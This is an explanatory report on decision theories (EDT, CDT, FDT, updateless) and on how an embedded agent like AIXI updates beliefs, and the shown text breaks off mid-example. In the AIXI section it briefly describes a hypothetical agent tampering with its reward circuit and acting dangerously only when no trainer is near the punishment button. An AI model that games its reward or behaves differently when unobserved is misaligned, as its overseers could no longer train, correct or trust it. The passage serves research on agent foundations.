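# Decision theories and which of them depend on naturalized induction

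## What a decision theory has to specify

A decision theory is a rule that selects an option based on what an agent believes and wants. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. This report covers normative decision theory, which concerns how an agent ought to choose. Psychologists and many economists instead study how people actually choose.

Almost every decision theory uses probabilities and has the agent revise them as evidence comes in. For a gambler or a doctor, this is usually straightforward. It is harder for an agent that treats itself as a physical thing inside the world it is reasoning about, because the agent must work out which parts of that world are itself. Some decision theories may be able to skip this step.

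### Expected utility

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* begins with an example in which rising water threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuer does not know which, and has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and blocking neither results in one death.

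The acts are the three things the rescuer can do. The states are the miners' two possible locations, A and B, and the rescuer neither knows nor controls which is the actual one. An act and a state together fix an outcome, here a number of survivors. A utility is a number measuring how good an outcome is from the agent's point of view. For simplicity, it equals the number of survivors here. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the rescuer thinks A and B equally likely, blocking A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and so does blocking B. Blocking neither has an expected utility of 9. So the rescuer should block neither, even though someone who knew where the miners were would block A or B instead.

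Survivors can be counted, but most outcomes have no obvious number to use as a utility. The standard way to assign one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out, is to ask the agent about lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. Setting them at 1 and 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and describe the same preferences, since only the relative distances are meaningful. The agent need not be selfish, because a utility function can also rank outcomes by other people's welfare.

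### World models, priors and posteriors

The miners' two states leave out nearly everything about the world. A world model is a complete description of a way the world might be, in physical terms and with no privileged point of view. An agent divides its probability among many such models. The prior is the probability it gives a model before taking some evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability it gives the model afterwards.

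Suppose the rescuer has a sensor that reports which shaft holds the miners and is right 96 times in 100. The sensor reports A. Beforehand, the rescuer assigned a probability of 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 to the miners being in A and the sensor reporting A, and 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to the miners being in B and the sensor reporting A. The report rules out the other 0.50, which was assigned to a report of B. Dividing 0.48 by the remaining 0.50 gives a posterior of 0.96 for shaft A. Blocking A now has an expected utility of 9.6, compared with 9 for blocking neither shaft, so the rescuer should block A.

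This way of updating is called conditionalisation: the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability conditional on what the agent has learned. There are strong arguments for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Brian Skyrms showed that an expected-utility maximiser who plans to learn in any other way will, in certain contrived sequences of choices, follow a strategy that is sure to turn out worse than another available to it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a conditionalising agent always has reason to look at free evidence that may bear on its decision. In the rescuer's case, looking at the sensor raises the expected number of miners saved by 0.6. These arguments help explain why most decision theories have updating built in. But the rescuer's calculation depended on knowing how probable a report of A was in each state, an assumption that is easy to accept when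 there are only two states and the sensor is labelled.

Everything so far fits into one formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(w if a; x) × U(w), summing over all world models w

Here a is an option, x is everything the agent has observed so far, and U(w) is the utility of world w. P(w if a; x) is the probability that w is the actual world, supposing that the agent takes a after observing x. The agent chooses the option with the highest total. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses nearly the same formula, with outcomes in place of whole worlds, to state three rival theories.

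### The five parts

To apply the formula, one needs a list of options, probabilities over world models, a rule for supposing that the agent takes an option, a rule for scoring the result, and an account of how earlier choices relate to later ones. A decision theory specifies these five things, though many theories leave one or two open.

The options are usually acts, but they can also be policies, which assign an act to every observation the agent might make. With three acts and two possible sensor reports, the rescuer has nine policies, among them "block whichever shaft the sensor indicates". Theories also differ on where acts belong in the model. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, states are features of the world outside the agent's control, and an act is a function from states to outcomes, so a state never includes what the agent does. Richard Jeffrey, in 1965, treated "the agent blocks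 shaft A" as a proposition like any other, true in some worlds and false in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Jeffrey's agent in effect views its own options from a third-person perspective, which is arguably a weakness. World models fit Jeffrey's theory better than Savage's, because a complete physical description of the world includes what the agent does.

Decision theorists mostly take the probabilities as given. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, note that their equation for evidential decision theory doesn't specify how to construct a consistent initial set of beliefs, and that this may be hard when the agent has beliefs about its own actions.

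Expected utility is the standard rule for scoring options, but it has critics. In an example due to the economist Maurice Allais, an agent faces two cases, each settled by a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first, the agent can have $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, the agent can have $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33 of those, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No assignment of utilities makes both decisions maximise expected utility, because the cases differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each case those tickets pay the same whichever option the agent takes. Some philosophers conclude that these people are making a mistake. Others, such as Lara Buchak, have built theories in which an agent's attitude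 to risk enters the scoring separately. Buchak's agents still need probabilities to score their options, so little is lost here by using expected utility.

A decision theory has to specify how earlier choices relate to later ones when an agent can foresee its own future decisions. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but once he hears them he will want to stay. A naive Ulysses sets off unbound, assuming he will stick to the plan. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he will change his mind and has the crew tie him to the mast. Some theorists defend resolute choice, in which an agent in suitable circumstances carries out the plan it first judged best, even if it would now prefer something else.

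An updateless agent compares whole policies using the probabilities it held before the observation, and uses the observation only to look up which act the chosen policy prescribes. In the mine, this leads to the same act that the rescuer chose after updating, because the policy of blocking whichever shaft the sensor indicates has a prior expected utility of 9.6, the highest of the nine policies. When the two methods lead to different acts, the situation typically involves something that responds to the policy itself, such as another agent who can predict it.

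### The supposition rule and Newcomb's problem

The remaining part, the supposition rule, specifies what "if" means in P(w if a; x). It determines what else changes when the agent imagines choosing an option.

A decision theory needs some such rule. In another of Schwarz's examples in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. She mistakenly holds the chance of passing fixed while varying the act. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. With utilities of 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

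All parties agree about the student, since studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. But an event can also be evidence of something it doesn't cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but doesn't cause it to. When an agent's act is evidence of something it doesn't cause, we have to interpret the word "if" more carefully.

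Newcomb's problem forced decision theorists to address this issue. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. The agent knows all this.

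| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The probability that the million is there if she takes only the opaque box can be read in more than one way. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, then on one reading the probability is 0.99, because that is how often people who take one box find the million. On another reading, the predictor has already acted and her choice cannot change what is in the box, so the probability is whatever she already gives to the money's being there, and it is the same for either act. These readings yield different totals, and the formula does not determine which to use.

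In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent supposes an act by conditioning on it, as though she had just learned that she would do it. In causal decision theory (CDT), she supposes the act while holding fixed everything it does not cause. In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), she supposes that her decision procedure produces a certain output wherever that procedure runs.

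All three are expected utility theories. In a 1999 book, the philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem that yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probability of a state given an act. Joyce holds that decision theories should be seen as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable, and Yudkowsky and Soares quote this view with approval. It fairly describes most of the dispute, but it understates how FDT also differs in its handling of observations, which could matter as much as the supposition rule for an agent inside its world.

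### Where the theories come from

Nozick's paper started a debate in academic philosophy that continues today. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested reading the formula causally. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in print in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. Skyrms and Lewis published their own causal versions soon afterwards.

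Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* traces a separate line of work that grew up largely outside universities. This work began on a mailing list called everything-list, where in March 2006 Wei Dai posted an early sketch of what became updateless decision theory. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* appeared that May. Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site, in February 2009, and it became the main venue for this work. Dai set out a fuller theory there that August, and Yudkowsky released a paper on "timeless decision theory" in 2010. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, opened a forum for such research in 2014 and supported the 2017 paper on FDT.

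These ideas can be hard to track down. Dai proposed one version of the updateless theory on a private mailing list in 2011, and the idea behind it became public only in a 2013 blog post by Vladimir Slepnev and a 2014 comment by Dai. Academic and non-academic work also overlap more than the venues suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares name the academic philosophers David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham alongside Dai and Drescher as people who had explored similar ideas.

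By 2017, decision theories were numerous and scattered enough to justify a catalogue. Caspar Oesterheld's *A comprehensive list of decision theories* (2017), a joint effort with Johannes Treutlein, is an attempt to collect and roughly classify all of them, including obscure and unpublished ones.

In the same year, Oesterheld claimed that naturalized induction affects EDT, CDT and most other theories, but not logical decision theories. Naturalized induction is the problem of assigning probabilities to world models when the reasoner is a physical part of those worlds. In logical decision theories, the agent chooses as if setting the output of its own decision algorithm. Testing Oesterheld's claim means checking whether each theory's formula requires the agent to have a posterior probability for a world that contains the agent.

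## How an agent inside its world updates on evidence

The rescuer in the mine knew how probable each sensor report was in each state. An agent outside the world it is reasoning about likewise knows how probable every possible observation is in each state.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, so he keeps every candidate in his head, but he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in any of them. He is a Cartesian agent, meaning that the model treats him as separate from his environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body could each exist without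 the other.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction gives a very general account of how a Cartesian agent could learn. Its hypotheses are all the programs that print a string of 0s and 1s when run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit of code halves the weight. As data arrive, the agent discards every program whose output contradicts them and rescales the weights of the rest.

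Suppose there are only three programs. An 8-bit program prints 0s forever, a 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 13-bit program prints 0101 and then 0s forever. The 8-bit program starts with most of the weight. Once the agent has seen 0101, it can rule out the 8-bit program, and the other two have weights of 2^−10 and 2^−13, a ratio of 8 to 1. Both print 0 next, but then the 10-bit program prints 1 and the 13-bit program prints another 0, so the agent expects that second symbol to be 1 with probability 8/9.

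Because the agent considers every program, it never does much worse than the best rule available to it. If that rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, 1,000 bits' worth of better predictions will rank it first. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, partly because there is no general way to tell which programs will keep producing output. Its admirers treat it as an ideal for judging practical methods.

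Marcus Hutter's AIXI turns this predictor into an agent. In each cycle AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes the actions as input and prints observations and rewards. In the formula that Demski and Garrabrant give, AIXI chooses its action at step k, looking ahead to step m, as follows:

a_k = arg max over a_k of Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ(q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m) 2^−ℓ(q)

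This formula is easiest to read from the right. For one complete imagined history, the last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that, when run on the universal machine U, would print the history's observations and rewards in response to its actions. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step m. The alternating sums and maxima average that reward over what the environment might send back, on the assumption that AIXI picks the best action at each later step.

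Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes actions as input and prints observations. An observation has likelihood 1 under hypothesis q if running q on the actions taken so far prints what AIXI received, and 0 otherwise. The output needs no interpretation because it consists only of observations. Since actions come from outside the program, one can suppose a different action by running the same program on a different input.

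### Removing the boundary

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she reasons about and tries to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it, and this alone causes problems for ordinary Bayesian updating. Even with unlimited memory she would have other problems, because nothing in the world marks where her inputs arrive, and a large enough world might contain other copies of her, each with its own inputs.

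Suppose one of Emmy's world models is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The rules and a starting pattern determine the state of every cell at every moment. When Emmy sees something red, she needs the probability of that observation in this world to update, but the model describes only cells and has no entry for "what Emmy sees". Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* (2017) describes this as a type mismatch between observations, which are something like numbers or strings, and world models, which contain atoms or other physical stuff.

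A bridge hypothesis fills the gap. It is a rule saying which physical states in a world model amount to the agent having a given observation. If the agent is unsure which bridge hypothesis b is right, the likelihood of an observation x in world w becomes

P(x | w) = Σ P(b | w) × P(x | w, b), summing over all bridge hypotheses b

The last factor is no harder to specify than it was for AIXI, since the physics and the bridge rule together determine what the agent observes. The difficult factor is P(b | w), the probability of a bridge rule given the physics, which even a complete list of what every cell does does not determine.

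AIXI has a fixed bridge rule. Rob Bensinger, who set out the problem in a series of LessWrong posts, points out in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that AIXI identifies its experiences with the outputs of programs and can never revise this. A designer could build a similarly fixed rule into a robot, but would have to be certain how the robot's perceptions arise from physics, and the rule would have to stay correct after every repair and upgrade.

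In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger admits that bridge hypotheses are "extremely awkward" but doubts that even an agent with a perfect understanding of physics could do without them. Some part of the agent has to take in data and some part has to hold expectations, and without a link between the two, the agent would gather observations but never learn from them. The only possible way to avoid them that he knew of was updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai and two others had raised with him.

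### Which hypotheses look simple

Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and an embedded agent presumably needs a similar preference for simplicity. But its hypotheses have two parts, the physics and the bridge, and simplifying one can make the other more complex.

Bensinger's toy example is an agent called Cai, which perceives only cyan, yellow and magenta. So far it has seen CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. Cai assumes that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that only its four direct neighbours can affect it. It reads each group of four colours as describing its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen.

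Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule: black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is more complicated. Adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white and a grey tile turns black. A black tile between two white tiles turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. In hypothesis B, the swapping rule is the only physical law, but the bridge rule is more complicated, because a grey tile looks magenta unless it lies to the north, where it looks cyan.

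The two hypotheses describe different worlds and predict different future colours. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that A needs 20 extra bits for its physics and B needs 12 extra bits for its bridge. If all bits count equally, B is 2^8 = 256 times as probable as A. If bridge bits count double, B's 12 bits count as 24, and A is 2^4 = 16 times as probable as B. Cai can't use the sixteen colours to choose between these ways of counting, because both hypotheses fit them perfectly. More colours would eventually favour one hypothesis over the other, but Cai may have to act before then.

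Bensinger also writes that an agent that penalizes complicated bridges too little can believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the agent penalizes them too much, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy argues that Cartesian agents face a related distortion. A Cartesian hypothesis has to output what the agent observes, such as the images from a camera. Physicists look for short, elegant equations, but the equations of quantum field theory don't directly specify what a camera will show when it turns two degrees to the right. The hypothesis must therefore contain both the physics and a long translation from quantum fields into pixels, so it is no longer simple. Kosoy takes this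 as a warning because the approach began with a preference for simple explanations.

Kosoy then asks what happens when someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics carries on as before. Another is that ordinary physics holds only while at least one pixel is lit, and that some physical constant changes as soon as they are all black. A physicist would immediately dismiss the second hypothesis, because it takes an enormously long description to pick out one particular camera in terms of fields and particles, and there is no reason for the laws of nature to depend on it. For the Cartesian agent, the extra clause adds very little length, because the agent's hypothesis already contains the translation into pixels and "all pixels black" is easy to state in those terms.

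The clause still adds some complexity to the hypothesis, so the agent will give ordinary physics more weight. The towel example therefore shows only that a Cartesian agent would take the changing constant far more seriously than it should, not that the agent would believe in it. How much this matters depends on what is at stake when the camera goes dark.

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses can include events from before it existed. A program that outputs the agent's observations can begin by simulating billions of years in which the agent is absent, if that is the shortest way to get the observations right. Kosoy's further objection, that a Cartesian agent can't make sense of evolution or cosmology because it defines everything in terms of its own experiences, is therefore too quick. *Law without law* (2017) goes further, taking an observer's experiences as fundamental and using Solomonoff's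 kind of probability to recover an external physical world. Still, the history in a Cartesian agent's program only serves to generate the agent's data, whereas Kosoy wants hypotheses that describe the world from no one's viewpoint. Her agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the world where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there, an idea that *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops formally.

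### Five worlds

Oesterheld uses an example to show where in the calculation the agent has to be found. The example has five world models, which might be cellular automata, each with a prior probability of 1/5. The agent observes x. Two of the worlds contain no agents, and a third has no agent that observes x. The other two are consistent with the observation.

| World | Contains an agent | Contains an agent observing x | Prior | Likelihood of x | Posterior |
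|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | No | No | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 1/5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 1/5 | 1 | 1/2 |

The update is the same as the rescuer's. Worlds 4 and 5 each had a prior of 1/5, and dividing that by their total of 2/5 gives each a posterior of 1/2.

The likelihoods used in the calculation come from the second and third columns. To fill in those columns, someone had to look at a grid of changing cells and judge which patterns were an agent observing x. That judgement doesn't follow from the automaton's rules or from conditionalisation, which takes the likelihoods as given. Oesterheld notes that the judgement is often uncontroversial. For example, a world containing only rocks contains no agents. Giving a rule that covers every case is much harder.

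Suppose world 3 contains a borderline process that is an agent observing x under one bridge hypothesis but not under another. If the agent accepts the first hypothesis, worlds 3, 4 and 5 each get a posterior of 1/3. If it gives the two hypotheses equal probability, the likelihood of x in world 3 is 1/2, and the posteriors are 1/5 for world 3 and 2/5 each for worlds 4 and 5. Each world's physics is the same in both cases.

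The agent must also identify itself when it chooses an action. Oesterheld supposes that the only agent observing x takes one of two possible actions in world 4 and the other in world 5. World 4 is then certain conditional on the first action, and world 5 conditional on the second, so an agent following evidential decision theory will take the first action if it prefers world 4. Setting up this calculation requires already knowing which physical events in each world are the agent's actions, as well as which are its observations.

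### The case against staying Cartesian

AIXI never has to fill in the second and third columns, but Bensinger argues that a physical machine built on AIXI's principles would misunderstand its own situation. He describes three symptoms.

The best-known symptom is the anvil problem, named by Yudkowsky. AIXI can consider dropping an anvil on its own head to learn what would happen. It weighs the sensory inputs it might receive afterwards, but not the possibility of receiving none, because its hypotheses are about streams of experience that continue. Another symptom is that AIXI's goals concern only its inputs. If it discovers the circuit that registers its rewards, it will tamper with the circuit rather than do whatever its designers meant to reward. Finally, AIXI doesn't recognise its hardware as itself. It may learn that a computer is attached to its camera, and even how that computer works,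 without inferring that changing the computer would change its own reasoning. For the same reason, it has little basis for predicting that upgrading the computer would be useful.

Three AIXI specialists commented on these posts anonymously. One argued that dying is effectively the same as receiving a blank observation and a fixed reward forever, which AIXI can already represent. An AIXI that hasn't yet learned that anvils are dangerous might drop one on itself, but so might any other learner, whether or not it understands its own algorithm. The same specialist said that AIXI can also model damage to its hardware. If tampering with the chip makes the robot raise its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left, then AIXI is in a different computable environment, which was among its hypotheses from the start. Another specialist thought the arguments don't show that AIXI would have trouble at any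 level of intelligence up to the human level. In this specialist's view, an AIXI with a body would model that body well enough to reason about modifying it, and humans don't fully understand themselves either.

These replies answer the charge that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction, but they do less to show that it would assign destruction a sensible probability. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Bensinger and a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia, is mostly about this second issue. Xia proposes adding programs that halt or that print a special symbol for death. Bensinger replies that a program with a special ending is longer than one that carries on as before, so an agent that has never seen the ending will assign it little probability. Xia counters that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor would readily predict 2 and then 0s forever. Bensinger agrees but says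 that a robot walking towards a cliff will not have experiences that resemble a neat countdown.

Xia also suggests training AIXI to fear danger by punishing it as it approaches the edge. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish rather than what would destroy it. It might notice that the punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and go to the edge when nobody is near the button.

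*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) later formalised part of this dispute. Because some programs stop producing output, AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. It proves that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with zero reward, much as the specialist had suggested. It also proves that the estimate tends to zero along the history AIXI actually lives through, however dangerous the environment is. AIXI can still keep assigning a high probability of death to courses of action it hasn't taken.

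These results give each side some support. AIXI can represent death, and it could in principle avoid dropping the anvil on itself indefinitely. But it concludes that it is safe merely because it has survived. Humans also see other people die or suffer brain damage, and they draw conclusions about themselves because they regard themselves as the same kind of thing. Bensinger thinks this is the important source of evidence. AIXI can predict what will happen to other people's brains, but it has no hypothesis in which it is the same kind of object.

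The charge that AIXI fixates on reward is a weaker argument against Cartesian updating, because the fixation comes largely from how Hutter defined AIXI's goal. Bensinger himself noted that Alex Mennen had proposed a variant of AIXI with preferences about the environment program rather than its own inputs. That variant would still update the way AIXI does.

AIXI's failure to see its hardware as itself is the failure most closely connected to decision theory. AIXI is uncomputable, and its hypotheses are all computable programs, so no hypothesis contains a complete AIXI. If two physically identical AIXIs met, neither could infer anything directly about its own computations from the other's. An agent needs to make that inference when it faces a copy of itself or a predictor that has simulated it. Hutter no longer disputes the general diagnosis. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal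 Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist and review several attempts to embed it.

### Finding instances and weighing worlds

An agent that uses physical world models has two problems, which Oesterheld treats separately. It must find its instances, meaning the physical processes in each world model that count as the agent. It must also decide whether containing more instances makes a world more probable. Only the first problem arises in the five-world example, because worlds 4 and 5 each contain one agent observing x. If world 5 contained two, the agent would have to choose between keeping the posteriors at 1/2 each and changing them to 1/3 for world 4 and 2/3 for world 5.

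The problem of weighing worlds can also arise on its own. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice, and the sleeper, who can't remember any earlier waking, has to say how probable heads is. People disagree about the answer even though they agree about who the sleeper is and how many wakings each outcome leads to. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, suggests that the classical theory of inference tacitly assumes an observer who exists before the experiment starts, whereas in problems of this kind the outcome affects whether observers exist and how many there are.

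Any rule for weighing worlds by their observers takes as input the number of the agent's instances in each world. The agent therefore has to find its instances before it can use the rule, and a solution to the weighing problem would not tell it which patterns in a cellular automaton to count.

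## Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in one factor of one formula. To isolate that factor, the agent's act has to be able to depend on facts about her that she doesn't know. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, build a model of this kind from three variables. The hidden state s covers whatever the agent doesn't know that may influence both her choice and its result. The act is a. The percept e is what she receives in return, and u(e) is its utility. The joint probability of all three is

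P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The middle factor represents the agent's beliefs about what she is likely to do in each hidden state, so an act can be evidence about that state as well as a means to an end. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, looking at cat pictures online is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence of bad air in the room. AIXI has nothing like this factor, because its actions come from outside its model of the world.

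An EDT agent conditions on the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(e | a) × u(e), where P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

A CDT agent intervenes on it:

EU(a) = Σ P(e | do(a)) × u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

In each line the first sum runs over percepts and the second over hidden states. Both agents use the same P(e | s, a), so they agree about what each act would lead to in each hidden state. But the EDT agent weights each hidden state by P(s | a), while the CDT agent weights it by P(s).

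### The do-operator

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It applies to a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. Each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it. Multiplying these distributions together gives the joint distribution. To find the distribution under do(a), one deletes the act's own factor from the product and fills in a wherever the act appears among another variable's parents. In the three-variable model this leaves

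P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) × P(e | s, a)

and summing over s gives the CDT agent's formula. On the graph, the operation cuts the arrow from s to a. The hidden state no longer helps to explain why the agent did a, so the act is no longer evidence about the hidden state. The arrow from a to e stays, and the percept still responds to the act.

Conditioning requires only the joint distribution, whereas intervening also requires the graph, and the choice of graph can change the answer. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can take any model, merge its hidden states into one, and move all the uncertainty into the chance that an act has a given result. The probabilities of acts and percepts stay the same, so the EDT agent chooses as before, and the CDT agent now makes the same choices. In Newcomb's problem, this would mean treating the million as a random result of the choice instead of something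 already in the box. That is plainly a bad description of the problem, but Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

### Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent starts out with a probability of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. In her model, she takes only that box with probability 0.99 if it is full and with probability 0.01 if it is empty. By Bayes' rule,

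P(full | one box) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99

and P(full | both boxes) is 0.01. With utility equal to dollars, the EDT agent's totals are

- opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She takes one box. The CDT agent uses 0.5 for both acts:

- opaque box only: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

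The CDT agent takes both boxes, and the 0.5 makes no difference to her choice. If she assigns probability p to the opaque box being full, her expected payoff is $1,000,000p from taking only that box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 from taking both, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent who knows herself well will expect the opaque box to be empty and will still take both.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the CDT agent's choice either. The EDT agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is why Everitt and colleagues think problems with this structure are fairly common. Such problems require only that P(s | a) differ from P(s) for some state s that the act a doesn't cause. Spouses predict each other's faithfulness and employers predict whether a worker can be trusted, usually more accurately than chance. Someone with access to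 an AI system's source code might do much better.

The prisoner's dilemma can also have this structure. In a version from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, two partners in crime each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. The agent is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. An EDT agent expects to serve 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent, so she stays silent. A CDT agent confesses, because confessing saves her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner doesn't.

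### What the versions of CDT hold fixed

The CDT calculation for Newcomb's problem held fixed whether the box was full. If the agent instead held fixed whether the prediction was right, with a probability of 0.99 that it was, one box would be worth 990,000 and two boxes 11,000, the same values that EDT gives. This would be a mistake, because whether the prediction is right depends on what she does. If the box is full, taking it alone makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. A causal theory therefore needs an account of what belongs to the causal background, and the founders of CDT gave different accounts.

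| Version | Expected utility of act A | Causal background |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper | Σ P(if A were done, O would result) × U(O) | Whatever would be the same whichever act the agent chose |
| Lewis | Σ P(K) × U(A and K) | K, a full hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend causally on her present acts |
| Skyrms | Σ P(K) × Σ P(C \| K and A) × U(C and K and A) | K, a full description of the relevant factors outside her influence (C describes factors she may influence) |
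| Joyce | Σ P^A(W) × U(W) | Whatever carries over when the probability of worlds without A moves to nearby worlds with A |
| Pearl | Σ P(e \| do(a)) × u(e) | Every variable in the graph that is not an effect of the act |

The versions also differ in how much they assume about what would have happened. Gibbard and Harper assume that for every act there is a fact about which outcome it would produce. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that their theory can give an act the wrong expected utility if this assumption fails. Suppose someone can buy a $100 ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" are both false in every world. Each has a probability of zero, so buying the ticket has an expected utility of zero, the same as declining it. Lewis and Skyrms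 avoid this by assuming only that each act would give the outcomes definite chances. Joyce allows that even the chances might be indeterminate.

These differences rarely affect what an agent should do. Gallow proves that the versions from Gibbard and Harper to Joyce agree whenever there is a fact about what each act would lead to, given some assumptions about how to describe outcomes. In Nozick's statement of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted, so all five versions treat the contents of the box as part of the background.

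### The smoking lesion and the kitten

The EDT agent usually ends up richer in Newcomb's problem, but EDT looks worse in another kind of case. In the 1950s, when smokers turned out to have much higher rates of cancer, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. If that were true, smoking would do no harm, but it would still be evidence of having the gene. An EDT agent who believed the companies would seem to have a reason to quit.

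Philosophers call this the smoking lesion problem. Since smoking is known to cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues use a parasite instead, in their toxoplasmosis problem. The parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10.

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pets the kitten | −9 | 1 |
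| Doesn't pet it | −10 | 0 |

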